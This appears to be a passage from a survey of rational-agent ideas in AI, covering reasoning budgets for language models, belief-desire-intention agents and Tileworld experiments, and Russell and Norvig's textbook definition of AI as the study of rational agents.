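Psychologists have used the same idea to explain human thought. Experiments since the 1970s have found many ways people depart from the classical theory of rational choice. An essay published by Edge suggests that these experiments may compare people with the wrong standard, since a decision to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car is of little use if it comes too late. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed this view into resource-rational analysis, which models people as maximizing expected utility minus a penalty for the computation used. One such model treats memory as a search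 that stops when further effort is unlikely to be worthwhile. In this model, the feeling of knowing a name before recalling it is useful because it indicates that the search is worth continuing.

Russell noted that one can explain people's so-called mistakes in this way "if you make enough assumptions". This is also the approach's weakness, because a researcher who can choose the costs of thinking after seeing the behaviour can make almost anything look optimal. Newell made a similar complaint about utilities. The explanation is more convincing when the researcher measures the costs separately or uses them to predict behaviour in a new task.

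### How long should a language model reason?

Since 2024, when to stop thinking has become a practical question for companies that sell language models, which are AI systems trained to generate text. Many of these models now write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Every token (a word or part of a word) takes time and money, and users can often choose how much reasoning they want. *Exstill* (2026) reports that OpenAI's reasoning models have effort settings from "none" to "max". Anthropic's developer guide *Steering thinking* describes a similar setting for the company's Claude models, which decide for each request whether to reason and for how long. Making that decision is metareasoning, although the model has learned to do it and need not calculate the value of each step.

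More reasoning does not always help. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models trivial questions surrounded by irrelevant mathematics. One question was how many fruits someone has if they have an apple and an orange. Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time with little or no reasoning, but only about 85–90% of the time when it reasoned at length. Those models are now old, and the questions were designed to mislead them. But in *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) also found that extra reasoning had diminishing returns and that models sometimes abandoned correct answers. The best amount of reasoning varied with the difficulty of the problem, so no single limit suits every question.

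*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) reports that models often continue long after their reasoning first contains enough to give the correct answer. Not all of the extra reasoning should be counted as waste, because the model lacks the answer key that lets an experimenter identify this point, and some of the extra reasoning may be checking.

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, ran a test closer to Russell and Subramanian's problem. They gave seven models mathematics exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions, with points marked beside each question and one token budget for the whole exam. A sensible strategy would be to start with questions that offer many points for little work. The models mostly worked through the questions in order and used fewer tokens on later ones, and the points had almost no effect on their approach. With 20 questions, all seven did worse than they did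 with an equal share of the budget for each question, by an average of 5 percentage points. With 5 questions, they did slightly better than with equal shares. Telling the models to plan made them attempt more questions, but did not make them favour the more valuable ones. Five of the models were fairly small and the other two were preview versions of DeepSeek-V4, so the strongest current models may do better.

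*Are More Tokens Rational?* (Hu, Roshan and Varma, 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion from a different task, in which models had to find which two variables determined an outcome. With few variables, the models tended to check one pair at a time. With more variables, they shifted toward using each observation to rule out many pairs at once. Nobody had rewarded them for saving computation, and Hu and colleagues took this as evidence that resource rationality emerges without such a reward. The result shows that models adapt their methods to the problem. But Hu and colleagues inferred how much computation each method needed instead of measuring it, so they did not establish that the models chose the method that needed less. A model could also adapt well within one problem and still divide its effort badly among several, as Fan and colleagues found.

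Some researchers use a separate component to decide when a model should stop reasoning. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents*, trained a small program to read a model's reasoning as it appears and decide when to cut it off. The training data recorded whether the model would have taken the same action if stopped earlier. On a simulated shopping task, one model used 42% fewer reasoning tokens with about the same success. The stopping rule takes little computation to run because most of the computation needed to find it was done beforehand, which is also how bounded optimality avoids the regress of reasoning about how long to reason.

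*Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) describes an agent that deliberates explicitly about how to use its computation. In tests with three leading models on four benchmarks, the agent beat agents without this step in every matched comparison at the main budget settings. The extra deliberation was therefore worth the computation it used in these tests. However, the paper notes that as runs grow longer, deciding what to do next "becomes work in its own right".

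## Belief, desire and intention: a rival account of agents

Bounded optimality gives designers a way to score a program but doesn't specify what the program should contain. In the 1980s, a philosopher and several AI researchers started instead from an agent's internal states, which they divided into beliefs about its surroundings, desires that may conflict, and intentions, which are the courses of action it has settled on. This became known as the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. Its most distinctive claim is that intentions are useful because they save an agent from constantly deciding what to do.

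### Intentions as commitments

Philosophers had often explained intentions in terms of desires and beliefs. On this view, someone who raises an arm intending to stop a cab wants a cab and believes that raising an arm will get one. The Stanford philosopher Michael Bratman called this the desire-belief model in *Two Faces of Intention*. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he developed an alternative that starts from intentions about the future.

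A traveller who wants to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday could decide now or wait until Sunday. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, a later summary of the theory, Bratman gave two reasons for deciding earlier. There may be little time to deliberate when the moment comes, and other people, such as the spouse who is coming to the airport, need to know what to expect. Once the traveller intends to take the flight, they have to work out how to get to the airport. Intentions also limit which options are worth considering. If the traveller also plans to meet a friend in the afternoon, they can rule out the afternoon limousine and compare only a later cab or bus.

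A person can want to spend Saturday evening both at the theatre and at a concert, but cannot rationally intend to do both while believing that this is impossible. Intentions also tend to persist, since people do not normally reconsider a question they have settled. Bratman therefore treated intention as a third state alongside belief and desire. Some philosophers, including David Velleman, have replied that a suitable combination of beliefs and desires could fill every role Bratman gave to intentions. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, argues that this dispute matters little for AI, because a designer has reason to represent intentions separately as long as they play a separate role in the system.

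It is harder to say when a person should reconsider an intention. Suppose the person has chosen the theatre, arrives, and finds that the tickets cost more than expected. If they thought again, they would choose the concert. The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared an intention to an interim report, which a person has no general reason to follow once it turns out to be based on a mistake. Bratman disagreed, because thinking again takes time and can upset other plans that depend on the first one. It may therefore be reasonable to buy the ticket anyway.

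People rarely calculate whether reconsidering is worthwhile. They rely on habits, and Bratman judged a failure to reconsider by whether the habit behind it serves the person's desires well enough in the long run. Bounded optimality is a similar standard for programs, based on their average results. Bratman restricted his test for people, partly to avoid a kind of "rule-worship", but conjectured that an unrestricted version might suit the design of artificial agents.

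### A design for an agent with limited time

In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988), Bratman, Israel and Pollack turned the theory into an outline for a machine, which researchers later called IRMA. They thought AI planning programs and decision theory each covered half of what such a machine needed to do. Planning programs worked out steps toward a given goal, usually on the assumption that the world would not change in the meantime. Decision theory compared options but took the list of options as given.

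In their design, a means-end reasoner proposes ways to complete the agent's existing plans, and an opportunity analyser proposes options in response to changes in the world. A filter then removes options incompatible with existing plans. The agent deliberates about the rest and adds whatever it chooses to its plans. The filter alone would make the agent miss emergencies and good opportunities, so a second mechanism, the filter override, lets through incompatible options that look important enough.

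Bratman and colleagues called an agent cautious when an option incompatible with its plan makes it reconsider, and bold when it carries on with the plan. They illustrated both with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets out to fix a blank screen and brings a replacement picture tube.

| What Rosie finds | What Rosie does | Does this pay? |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast is turned down | Reconsiders and turns it up | Yes, it saves a tube |
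| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better | Reconsiders and repairs it | No, the gain is smaller than the cost of deliberating |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Reconsiders and replaces it anyway | No, the plan stays the same |
| There is a spare tube, worse than the one Rosie brought | Carries on | Yes |
| The spare is slightly better, and comparing them would be easy | Carries on | No |
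| The spare is slightly better, but comparing them would displace important work | Carries on | Yes |

No override can get all six cases right. An override that let through only the options worth changing the plan for would already have made the decision, leaving the agent nothing to deliberate about. The designer can only adjust the override to suit the agent's usual work. If tubes are expensive, Rosie should reconsider whenever there is an alternative to using one, but if the available tubes are all much the same, it should use the one it brought.

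### Logics of intention

Other researchers tried to state exactly what an agent commits to when it forms an intention. In *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), Cohen and Levesque offered a formal theory that could serve as a specification for artificial agents. Its central idea is the persistent goal. An agent has a persistent goal if it wants something to become true, believes that it is not true yet, and will not give up the goal until it believes that it has succeeded or that success is impossible. An agent intends an action if it has a persistent goal to have done the action and to have believed, just beforehand, that it was about to do it.

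Cohen and Levesque designed this definition to capture the roles that Bratman gave to intentions, but it builds intention out of beliefs and goals, a kind of reduction Bratman had opposed. Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, describes several odd consequences of the definition that Munindar Singh had found. For example, an agent that has just done something cannot intend to do it again, because a persistent goal must be something the agent believes is not yet true.

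Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, at the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute, kept intention as a separate primitive. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) proposed a logic in which an agent considers many possible worlds, each a tree whose branches represent the actions open to the agent. The agent believes whatever is true in all its belief worlds, and its goals and intentions are defined in the same way. Each belief world must contain a smaller goal world with only the branches the agent wants, and each goal world must contain an intention world with only the branches it has chosen. The agent therefore cannot adopt a goal that it believes is out of reach.

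A test for such logics is whether a patient can intend to have a tooth filled, and believe that this always hurts, without intending the pain. Rao and Georgeff's logic allows this because an agent's goal and intention worlds can include some that match none of its belief worlds. The agent wants only what is true in all its goal worlds and intends only what is true in all its intention worlds. If the filling is painless in at least one world of each kind, the patient neither wants nor intends the pain.

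The logic also defines three degrees of commitment. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also drops the intention if it stops believing that success is possible, and an open-minded agent drops it if it no longer has the goal. The rule for single-minded commitment to making φ true is:

INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) → inevitable [INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ))]

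Here ◇φ means that φ becomes true at some point, "inevitable" means on every future branch, "optional" means on at least one, and U means "until". In words, an agent that intends to bring about φ keeps that intention until it believes φ is true or no longer believes φ is possible.

Another axiom requires the agent to give up every intention eventually. A blindly committed agent may give up an intention only when it believes it has succeeded, so it must eventually believe this. Rao and Georgeff noted that the proof holds whether or not the agent ever acts on its intentions. They proved a more useful theorem by also assuming that the agent does only what it intends and that its actions do not end its belief that success is still possible.

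### A delivery robot and a blocked corridor

An agent cannot prove theorems in this logic every time it needs to act, because the proofs might never finish. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) described a simpler program that runs in a loop. It stores beliefs as plain facts about the present, with no "if" or "or". A programmer writes a library of plans, each with an event that triggers it, a condition that must hold, and a list of steps. An intention is a stack of these plans, with the main task at the bottom and the current step at the top.

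Suppose a robot is taking a parcel to room 12 along the east corridor and finds a locked door. It adds this discovery to its queue of events, and the next cycle of the loop goes as follows.

1. The robot looks up plans triggered by a blocked route and checks their conditions. "Take the lift and use the west corridor" requires a working lift, which the robot believes it has. "Ask someone to open the door" requires a person nearby, and there is none. "Wait by the door" has no condition.
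2. It deliberates between waiting and the detour, and chooses the detour.
3. It puts the detour on the stack, above the intention to deliver the parcel.
4. It carries out one action, which is to turn around.
5. It adds any new events to the queue, such as a request to collect a parcel from room 3.
6. It checks whether it has achieved anything it intended. It hasn't delivered the parcel yet, so that intention stays.
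7. It drops intentions that have become impossible, including the one to go through the locked door.

The robot does not reconsider whether to deliver the parcel, though it would if every route were blocked or, depending on its commitment strategy, if a more urgent request came in. In 1996, Rao based a programming language called AgentSpeak(L) on this kind of program. In AgentSpeak(L), a programmer would write the detour as a rule with a trigger, a condition and a body.

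The robot has objectives that an engineer could point to in its memory, unlike the taxi that only follows a braking rule. Rao and Georgeff accepted that a system could meet a BDI specification without separate data structures for beliefs, desires and intentions, but thought such structures made systems easier to maintain and helped them communicate with people and other programs.

### Tileworld

Whether commitment helps an agent is partly an empirical question, and Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette built Tileworld in 1990 to study it. Tileworld is a simulated grid on which an agent scores points by pushing tiles into holes while avoiding obstacles. Holes appear and disappear as the agent works, so its chosen hole may vanish before the agent gets there, or a better one may open nearby. Their agent reconsidered its target only if a new hole was worth more than the current one by a margin the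 researchers could vary.

David Kinny and Georgeff ran experiments on a simplified version in 1991. They replaced the points margin with a timer and compared three kinds of agent. A cautious agent reconsidered at every tick, a middling agent after a fixed number of ticks, and a bold agent only after finishing its plan. They also varied how quickly the world changed. According to Cariani, bold agents did better when it changed slowly, because they wasted no time deliberating, and cautious agents did best when it changed very fast.

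In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the work in a richer Tileworld, where the agent also had to refuel and earned more for tiles that matched the shape of the hole. The experiment tested each combination of 14 degrees of commitment and 11 rates of change 51 times, for a total of 7,854 runs of 80,000 ticks each. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered before finishing a plan, while the least committed one stopped to assess every change it perceived.

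The most committed agent had the higher average score at every rate of change. The gap was statistically significant at all rates except the slowest and the fastest, and was largest at intermediate rates. Pollack attributed this pattern to two opposing effects. In a slow world, few new options appear and the agent has plenty of time to consider them, so ignoring them helps little. As the world speeds up, deliberating does more harm, but so does missing an opportunity, because the agent can complete only a small share of the available tasks.

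Pollack's results therefore agree with Cariani's summary of Kinny and Georgeff about the value of commitment in general, but not about the fastest worlds. One likely reason is that Kinny and Georgeff's bold agent ignored everything until it had finished, whereas Pollack's agent could respond to sufficiently important options. The richer Tileworld also had more to deliberate about, which would have penalized the cautious agent. In either case, the best degree of commitment depends on the environment, so a designer has to know something about the environment before deciding how committed the agent should be.

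### Landing aircraft at Sydney

By 1995, Rao and Georgeff's group was testing a BDI system on real air traffic. *OASIS (Optimal Aircraft Sequencing using Intelligent Scheduling)* describes the system as a prototype for Sydney's Kingsford Smith airport. The system predicted landing times, worked out the landing order with the least total delay, and advised controllers how to achieve it. Rao and Georgeff reported that it was running in parallel trials on live radar data. Each arriving aircraft had its own software agent, and other agents modelled the wind, checked flight paths and arranged the sequence. As many as 70 or 80 agents ran at once.

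The sequencing agent was single-minded. It kept to its chosen landing order until it believed that all the aircraft had landed, or no longer believed that the next one could arrive on time. If the wind changed but every aircraft could still meet its slot, the agent left the order alone. Under classical decision theory, it should have recalculated the whole sequence, because a better one might have become available. An aircraft can reach the runway at a given moment by many combinations of speed and height. The aircraft agents also saved time because the programmers had written plans for only the most fuel-efficient combinations.

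Rao and Georgeff gave no figures for how well OASIS performed, so the trial is evidence that a BDI system could handle the task at the required speed, but not that it outperformed other designs. They also reported that, in an air-combat simulator, replacing rules written in Fortran with BDI plans cut the time needed to change a pilot's tactics from two months to less than a day.

### Is an intention just a stored decision?

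Decision theorists doubted that an agent needs intentions as well as beliefs and desires. Probabilities can represent its beliefs and utilities its desires, and together these determine the best action. Rao and Georgeff accepted much of this argument. They defined an agent's intentions as the output of its most recent decision, and argued that the agent should store that output because it does not have time to decide again at every step.

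They also showed how to convert a decision tree into a BDI model. For the taxi choosing between a tunnel with a 20% chance of a jam and a slow road, the conversion replaces the uncertain event with a separate world for each outcome. In one world, with probability 0.8, the tunnel is worth 100 and the slow road 85. In the other, with probability 0.2, the tunnel is worth 0 and the slow road is still worth 85. The probabilities become the taxi's beliefs and the payoffs its desires. Maximizing expected utility selects the slow road, so the taxi's intention worlds contain only that route.

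Up to this point, the two accounts are equivalent. Rao and Georgeff's logic then replaces the numbers with yes-or-no values, so the taxi either believes something or does not, and either desires it or does not. This is useful when nobody has good estimates, but it discards information that can determine the choice. If the chance of a jam falls to 10%, the tunnel becomes the better route, but in the simplified model the taxi still believes only that a jam is possible, so something outside the logic has to choose the route.

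Later researchers related intentions to Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of choices made in sequence. The solution to such a process is a policy, which gives an action for every situation. Following the policy from the robot's present position produces a course of action that it could adopt as an intention. Conversely, an intention provides part of a policy, covering the situations that the robot expects to meet on its way. Working out only that part takes much less computation, but it leaves the robot without a planned action if it meets something unexpected, such as a locked door.

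An agent can also treat whether to reconsider as a decision in its own right. Cariani describes a Tileworld agent by Martijn Schut and colleagues that divides its average distance from all squares on the board by the number of new holes. It reconsiders if the result is smaller than its distance from the hole it has chosen. Suppose the chosen hole is 5 steps away and the average distance is 8. With one new hole, the result is 8 and the agent carries on. With two, the result is 4 and it reconsiders.

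Cariani objects that this rule ignores how much the holes are worth, and doubts that such a simple test counts as reasoning about reasoning. Cariani proposes that an agent reconsider when an incompatible option is much better in some respect that it can check with almost no effort, such as the number of points a hole is worth. This is close to Pollack and Ringuette's original rule, but also applies to other tasks. The test can be wrong, since an option can be much better in one respect and worse overall, but the agent can discover that when it deliberates.

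### Why BDI stayed in multi-agent research

BDI had its greatest influence in research on systems of several agents, where commitment also helps agents coordinate. An agent that keeps recalculating its best action may be hard to work with, because its partners cannot rely on its earlier plans. Bratman had given coordination as one of the two main reasons for having intentions. Researchers extended Cohen and Levesque's theory to joint intentions, and Creel reports that Nick Jennings used the extended theory in industrial robotics and Milind Tambe used it in a system for teamwork among agents.

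The account was less suitable as a definition of the whole field. Rao and Georgeff thought there was no single correct set of axioms for BDI agents and described twelve systems for designers to choose from. The programs also relied on plans that people wrote by hand. This was sometimes an advantage. Creel cites Georgeff's example that few people would want an air-traffic control system that changes its own behaviour while running. But handwritten plans left BDI with little to offer researchers mainly interested in learning.

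BDI also has no standard of success of its own. An agent can have consistent beliefs, desires and intentions, follow its commitment strategy perfectly, and still do its job badly because its plans are poor. Researchers tested how committed an agent should be by measuring its score in Tileworld.

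## The 1995 textbook that defined AI as building rational agents

Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* started with a standard for judging an agent's success, which the BDI model lacked, and left open what an agent should contain. The introductory textbook ran to more than 900 pages and covered a field whose communities had developed their methods largely separately. A student could take courses in search, theorem proving, planning, vision and neural networks without learning why they were all called AI.

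In the preface to the second edition of *Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Russell and Norvig explained that they wanted to put what was known into a common framework instead of telling the history of each subfield. They apologized to people whose subfields this had made harder to recognize. Subramanian (1994), in *A review of Russell and Norvig's new AI text*, praised them for presenting AI as related design principles "rather than a grab bag of tricks". Subramanian was not a neutral judge, since he was Russell's co-author on bounded optimality, but the phrase describes well what the book was meant to replace.

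### Four kinds of definition

Russell and Norvig first sorted other people's definitions of AI by two questions. Does the definition concern thought or behaviour? And does it measure success against people, or against an ideal standard, which they called rationality? *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the third edition (2010), gives the four combinations these names:

| | Measured against people | Measured against an ideal |
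|---|---|---|
| **Thought** | Thinking humanly | Thinking rationally |
| **Behaviour** | Acting humanly | Acting rationally |

Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver is the example of thinking humanly, because they compared its reasoning steps with those of people solving the same problems. A machine acts humanly if it passes Alan Turing's test, which means giving written answers that an interrogator can't tell from a person's. Programs that derive correct conclusions from premises think rationally. A system acts rationally if it does the right thing, given what it knows.

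The second and third editions fill each box with two definitions from other books, and some of them fit poorly. Patrick Winston's definition appears under thinking rationally, but it concerns the computations that make it possible to "perceive, reason, and act", which includes behaviour. Nils Nilsson's appears under acting rationally, but it describes AI as concerned with intelligent behaviour in artifacts and mentions no ideal standard. The other definition in that box, by Poole and colleagues, is the only one of the eight that mentions agents. The Nilsson and Poole definitions both date from 1998, so neither can have been in the first edition.

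*What Is AI?*, the opening section of the fourth edition (2021), keeps the two questions and drops the quotations. That was probably wise, because the questions are better for classifying research aims than for classifying researchers. Newell, for example, built a program meant to think like a person and later proposed a principle of rationality for predicting what agents do.

### More general than logic

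Russell and Norvig gave two arguments for choosing rational action. One was that it is more general than correct reasoning.

Research on reasoning had a long history, from Aristotle's syllogisms to the logical notation of the 19th century. But resolution had turned out to be too weak for hard problems, and a few hundred facts could exhaust the resources of any computer that had no guidance about which steps to try first. Everyday knowledge was also hard to state in logic, especially when it was uncertain.

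A separate argument is that rational action is more general than correct inference, which is only one way to act rationally. Someone who touches a hot stove does better to pull back by reflex than to deliberate first. And sometimes an agent has to act even though no action is provably correct, as in McCarthy's taxi example, where both routes to the airport can jam.

A defender of logic could reasonably reply to the second example that the taxi can infer which route has the higher expected utility from facts about probabilities and utilities, and then take it. Uncertainty therefore calls for different premises, but not necessarily for something other than inference. The stove is a better example because the reflex works only by avoiding the delay of inference. The machine needs no inference when it acts, even if an engineer used inference to choose the reflex.

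The definition of AI as the study of rational agents is broad enough to cover the aims it was meant to replace. Russell and Norvig listed the Turing test among the environments an agent might operate in. If the performance measure rewards convincing the interrogator, imitating a person is rational. The definition therefore doesn't specify what to build until someone chooses a performance measure and an environment.

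### A standard that designs can be derived from

Russell and Norvig also argued that rationality is easier to develop scientifically than a human standard. Human behaviour is adapted to one particular environment and can be defined only as everything that people do. *Introduction* describes rationality as "mathematically well defined and completely general", and says engineers can derive designs from it that provably meet the standard. The chapter compares AI with aeronautics, which made progress when inventors stopped imitating birds and studied aerodynamics.

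An example in the third edition shows what such a proof involves. Russell and Norvig describe a robot vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. It perceives which square it is in and whether that square is dirty. If the square is dirty, it sucks up the dirt; otherwise, it moves to the other square. It scores one point for each clean square at each of 1,000 time steps, and clean squares stay clean.

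If both squares start dirty, the robot cleans one, moves, and cleans the other, scoring 1, 1 and 2 points on those three steps. It then scores 2 on each of the remaining 997 steps, for a total of 1,998. No robot could do better, because the job takes at least three steps. But if every move loses a point, the robot ends with only 1,000, because it keeps shuttling between the clean squares and makes 998 moves in all. A robot that stopped moving once both squares were clean would score 1,997. The program is therefore rational only under the first measure.

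This proof supports the argument up to a point, since nobody could prove in the same way that a program thinks like a person. But it needs an exact scoring rule, a known map, reliable sensors and a guarantee that clean squares stay clean. A taxi's designers have none of these, and even for the vacuum cleaner, a small change to the scoring rule changed whether it counted as rational. Rationality is completely general as a template, but it is mathematically well defined only once someone fills in the details. *What Is AI?* is slightly more cautious than the third edition, stating that designers can "often" work back from the standard to a design that provably achieves it.

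### The ideal rational agent

The definition itself is in the second chapter of the 1995 book. For each possible percept sequence, meaning everything the agent has perceived so far, an ideal rational agent "should do whatever action is expected to maximize its performance measure". The expectation is based on the evidence in that sequence and the agent's built-in knowledge. In symbols:

f(p) = argmax E[score | p, K, a], over all actions a in A

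Here f is the agent function, p is the percept sequence, K is the built-in knowledge, and A is the set of actions available. The score should cover a long period, because someone who judged a cleaner only by the first hour of a shift would favour one that started fast and then did nothing.

Russell and Norvig did not claim to have invented this standard. Their historical notes credit Eric Horvitz and colleagues with suggesting in 1988 that AI could be based on maximizing expected utility. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (2021) dropped the word "ideal" but otherwise kept the definition almost unchanged, even though they no longer assumed that a machine knows its full objective.

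### Why not use a lookup table?

The definition constrains only what the agent does, so a program that never reasons could satisfy it. Such a program could store every percept it receives and look up the right action for the whole sequence in a table.

This is practical for a very small task. One of the book's exercises concerns a vacuum cleaner on a grid of four squares, at most two of them dirty. It can always finish within nine actions. Its three sensors detect bumps, dirt and its home square, and each is either on or off, so there are eight possible percepts. The table needs 8 + 8<sup>2</sup> + … + 8<sup>9</sup> = 153,391,688 entries. If the designer makes sure the cleaner needs only the dirt sensor, the total falls to 2 + 2<sup>2</sup> + … + 2<sup>9</sup> = 1,022.

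A table for chess would need about 35<sup>100</sup> entries, or roughly 10<sup>154</sup>, but the observable universe has fewer than 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Russell and Norvig added that the designer would take a very long time to build the table and that an agent would take forever to learn the entries. They did not accept the simpler objection that a table can't be intelligent. A table with the right entries would do exactly what they wanted, so they thought a critic had to explain why a program that reasons is better.

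They also objected that a table has no autonomy, because the designer has worked out every action in advance, and that the agent would fail if its environment changed unexpectedly. This objection is less convincing, because a complete table has a row for every possible history, including those in which a taxi's brakes begin to fail. The taxi would respond wrongly only if the designer had filled in those rows incorrectly.

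The third edition replaces this objection with a better one. Even when a table is small enough to build, the designer has no guidance on what to put in it. For example, telling designers to write down the right action for every situation does not help them if they do not know how a taxi should drive.

Engineers once looked up square roots in large tables, which a five-line program for Newton's method has since replaced. Russell and Norvig thought AI could do the same for intelligent behaviour in general, by finding fairly small programs that produce the same behaviour as an enormous table of actions.

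### Autonomy as learning from experience

In 1995, Russell and Norvig defined a system as autonomous "to the extent that its behavior is determined by its own experience". If a clockmaker knew when a clock's owner would fly to Australia and set the clock to adjust itself that day, the clock would show the right time, but the intelligence would belong to the clockmaker.

Their other example was the dung beetle, which plugs its nest with a ball of dung. If someone takes the ball away while the beetle is carrying it, the beetle doesn't notice and still makes the motions of plugging the nest, because evolution has built in the assumption that the ball will be there. Russell and Norvig wanted designers to give an agent enough knowledge to get by while it learned, since an agent that started with none would have to act at random.

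Most people mean something else by an autonomous machine. According to a footnote, the word had come to mean roughly "not under the immediate control of a human", and the book's sense is stronger, but it is really a different sense. A driverless taxi that follows fixed rules is autonomous in the ordinary sense but has little autonomy in the book's. A taxi that learns quickly from experience while a human instructor supervises every turn is the reverse. The book's sense also does not include choosing one's own standard of success, which comes from outside the agent.

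The definition of autonomy also fits the lookup table poorly. The table's actions depend on everything the agent has perceived, so in one sense experience completely determines its behaviour, yet Russell and Norvig gave it no autonomy at all. They seem to have cared about where the right answers came from. An observer cannot tell this from behaviour, because a learning program and a complete table could have the same agent function.

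Later editions connect autonomy more closely with rationality. In the third, an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own percepts (the fourth adds "learning processes"), and a rational agent should learn what it can to make up for gaps and errors in that knowledge. Learning raises the expected score whenever the designer's knowledge is incomplete, which is a reason for autonomy that the 1995 definition lacked. But an agent can be rational without learning anything if its designer knows the environment completely and can predict everything in it.

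### Four designs for a taxi

Russell and Norvig described four kinds of program that could replace the table, and used the automated taxi to show what each one adds.

A simple reflex agent acts on its current percept alone. In an automated taxi, the program turns the camera image into a description, such as "the car in front is braking", finds the first rule that matches, and carries out that rule's action, in this case braking. This works if a single image contains enough information. Newer American cars of the time had a central brake light, which made braking easy to recognize. On older cars, brake lights and tail lights might look the same in a single image, so the taxi might brake all the time or never.

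The next design adds internal state, a record of things the agent can't currently perceive. If the taxi stores the previous image, it can detect when two red lights come on together. It can also keep track of cars in the next lane when it isn't checking its mirror. To update this record, the program needs information about how the world changes by itself (an overtaking car gets closer) and how the taxi's own actions change it (after five minutes of driving north on a freeway, the taxi is about five miles further north). The agent still chooses actions by matching rules.

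A taxi that follows rules of this kind cannot choose which way to turn at a junction unless the designer wrote the rules for one destination. A goal-based agent stores the destination and predicts where each turn would lead. It may take longer to decide than a reflex agent, but it is easier to change. A passenger can give it a new address, whereas a reflex taxi would need a new set of rules. If it starts to rain, the goal-based taxi can revise its estimate of how well its brakes work, which changes all the behaviour that depends on that estimate. Someone would have to rewrite many of the reflex taxi's rules to make the same change.

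A goal-based taxi, like an agent that follows Newell's principle, has no reason to prefer a quick route to a slow one if both reach the airport. A utility-based agent can trade speed against safety and compare uncertain options, such as the tunnel and the slow road. But it may have to compare several courses of action, while a goal-based agent can take the first one that works.

The definition does not rank these designs by how rational they are. The robot that cleans two squares is a simple reflex agent, and under its original scoring rule no utility-based agent could score higher. The more elaborate designs are useful when an environment is hard to perceive or predict, or when the agent's task may change.

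### A place for each subfield

The agent also gave Russell and Norvig a way to organize the rest of the book. They could introduce each set of methods as a solution to a problem that some agent faces. Subramanian thought the chapter on agents brilliant because it explained why people had built AI's algorithms in the first place. With the taxi as the agent, the main subfields might fit together like this:

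| Subfield | What it could do for the taxi |
|---|---|
| Search | Find a sequence of turns on a known map |
| Logic | Work out from general facts that a street is closed to traffic |
| Planning | Arrange steps that depend on one another, such as refuelling before a long trip |
| Probability and decision theory | Weigh the chance of a jam against the time a route would save |
| Learning | Improve its estimate of how far it takes to stop on a wet road |
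| Vision and language | Recognize brake lights and understand the passenger |

The methods an agent needs depend partly on its environment. Russell and Norvig asked whether the agent can perceive everything relevant, whether its actions have predictable results, whether each decision is separate from later ones, whether the world stays the same while the agent thinks, and whether the possible percepts and actions are limited and distinct. Chess without a clock meets all of these conditions except separate decisions, so a program can rely on search, whereas driving a taxi meets none of them.

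The scheme connects some subfields better than others. Planning is about choosing actions, and Subramanian noted that the book presents planning methods as special cases of logical reasoning. But the book also lists a satellite image analyser as an agent whose action is to print a description of the scene. This fits the definition but gives little help to someone trying to recognize objects in pictures. Russell and Norvig make a similar point in the third edition, where they write that one could treat a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4", but that doing so "would hardly aid our understanding of the calculator".

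Later editions of the textbook changed which subjects it emphasised but kept the agent as its unifying theme. In the second edition's preface, Russell and Norvig argued that the need to learn in unknown environments favoured explicit knowledge and reasoning. By the fourth edition, they were giving more attention to machine learning than to hand-written knowledge.

### The computation the definition leaves out

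Russell and Norvig acknowledged that perfect rationality takes too much computation to be achievable in complicated environments. *Introduction* still adopts it as a working hypothesis because it simplifies the analysis and suits most of the field's foundational material. Two later chapters cover decisions under time pressure.

That concession weakens the argument that engineers can derive designs that provably meet the standard, because they can do so for the two squares of carpet but not for the taxi.

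The simplification is easy to defend for teaching, since students can understand what the best action is before they learn how to approximate it. It is harder to defend for designing agents, as Russell himself argued in the same year, together with Subramanian.

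## How the definition spread

Russell and Norvig define AI as the study of agents, and a good agent as one that maximizes its expected performance. Textbook authors, curriculum committees and lawmakers adopted the first idea much more readily than the second.

### Textbooks before and after 1995

Earlier textbooks mostly arranged AI by technique. Patrick Winston's *Artificial Intelligence*, the textbook for MIT's AI course, first came out in 1977, and its third edition (1992) covered ways to represent and use knowledge, then learning, vision and language. Elaine Rich and Kevin Knight's *Artificial Intelligence* (1991) started with search, moved on to knowledge representation, and left most other subjects for a part on advanced topics. Rich and Knight defined AI as the study of how to make computers do things that people currently do better. They admitted that under this definition the field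 would keep changing as computers improved. Chess, for example, would have stopped counting as AI in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion.

Two textbooks published in 1998 were organized around agents. Nils Nilsson's *Artificial Intelligence: A New Synthesis* started with agents that only reacted to their current input, and gradually added abilities such as memory, planning and communication. His 1980 textbook had presented much of the same material as methods for rule-based programs. In *Computational Intelligence*, David Poole, Alan Mackworth and Randy Goebel defined their subject as the design of intelligent agents.

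Poole and his co-authors called an agent intelligent if its actions suit its circumstances and goals, if it is flexible and learns from experience, and if it chooses appropriately given its limited perception and computing power. Choosing appropriately is a weaker standard than maximizing, and the last condition allows for the computational limits that Russell and Norvig's definition leaves out. In a later textbook, Poole and Mackworth kept the focus on agents and counted worms, thermostats and countries among them. Even an expert system that only gives advice can be part of an agent if a person supplies its observations and carries out its recommendations.

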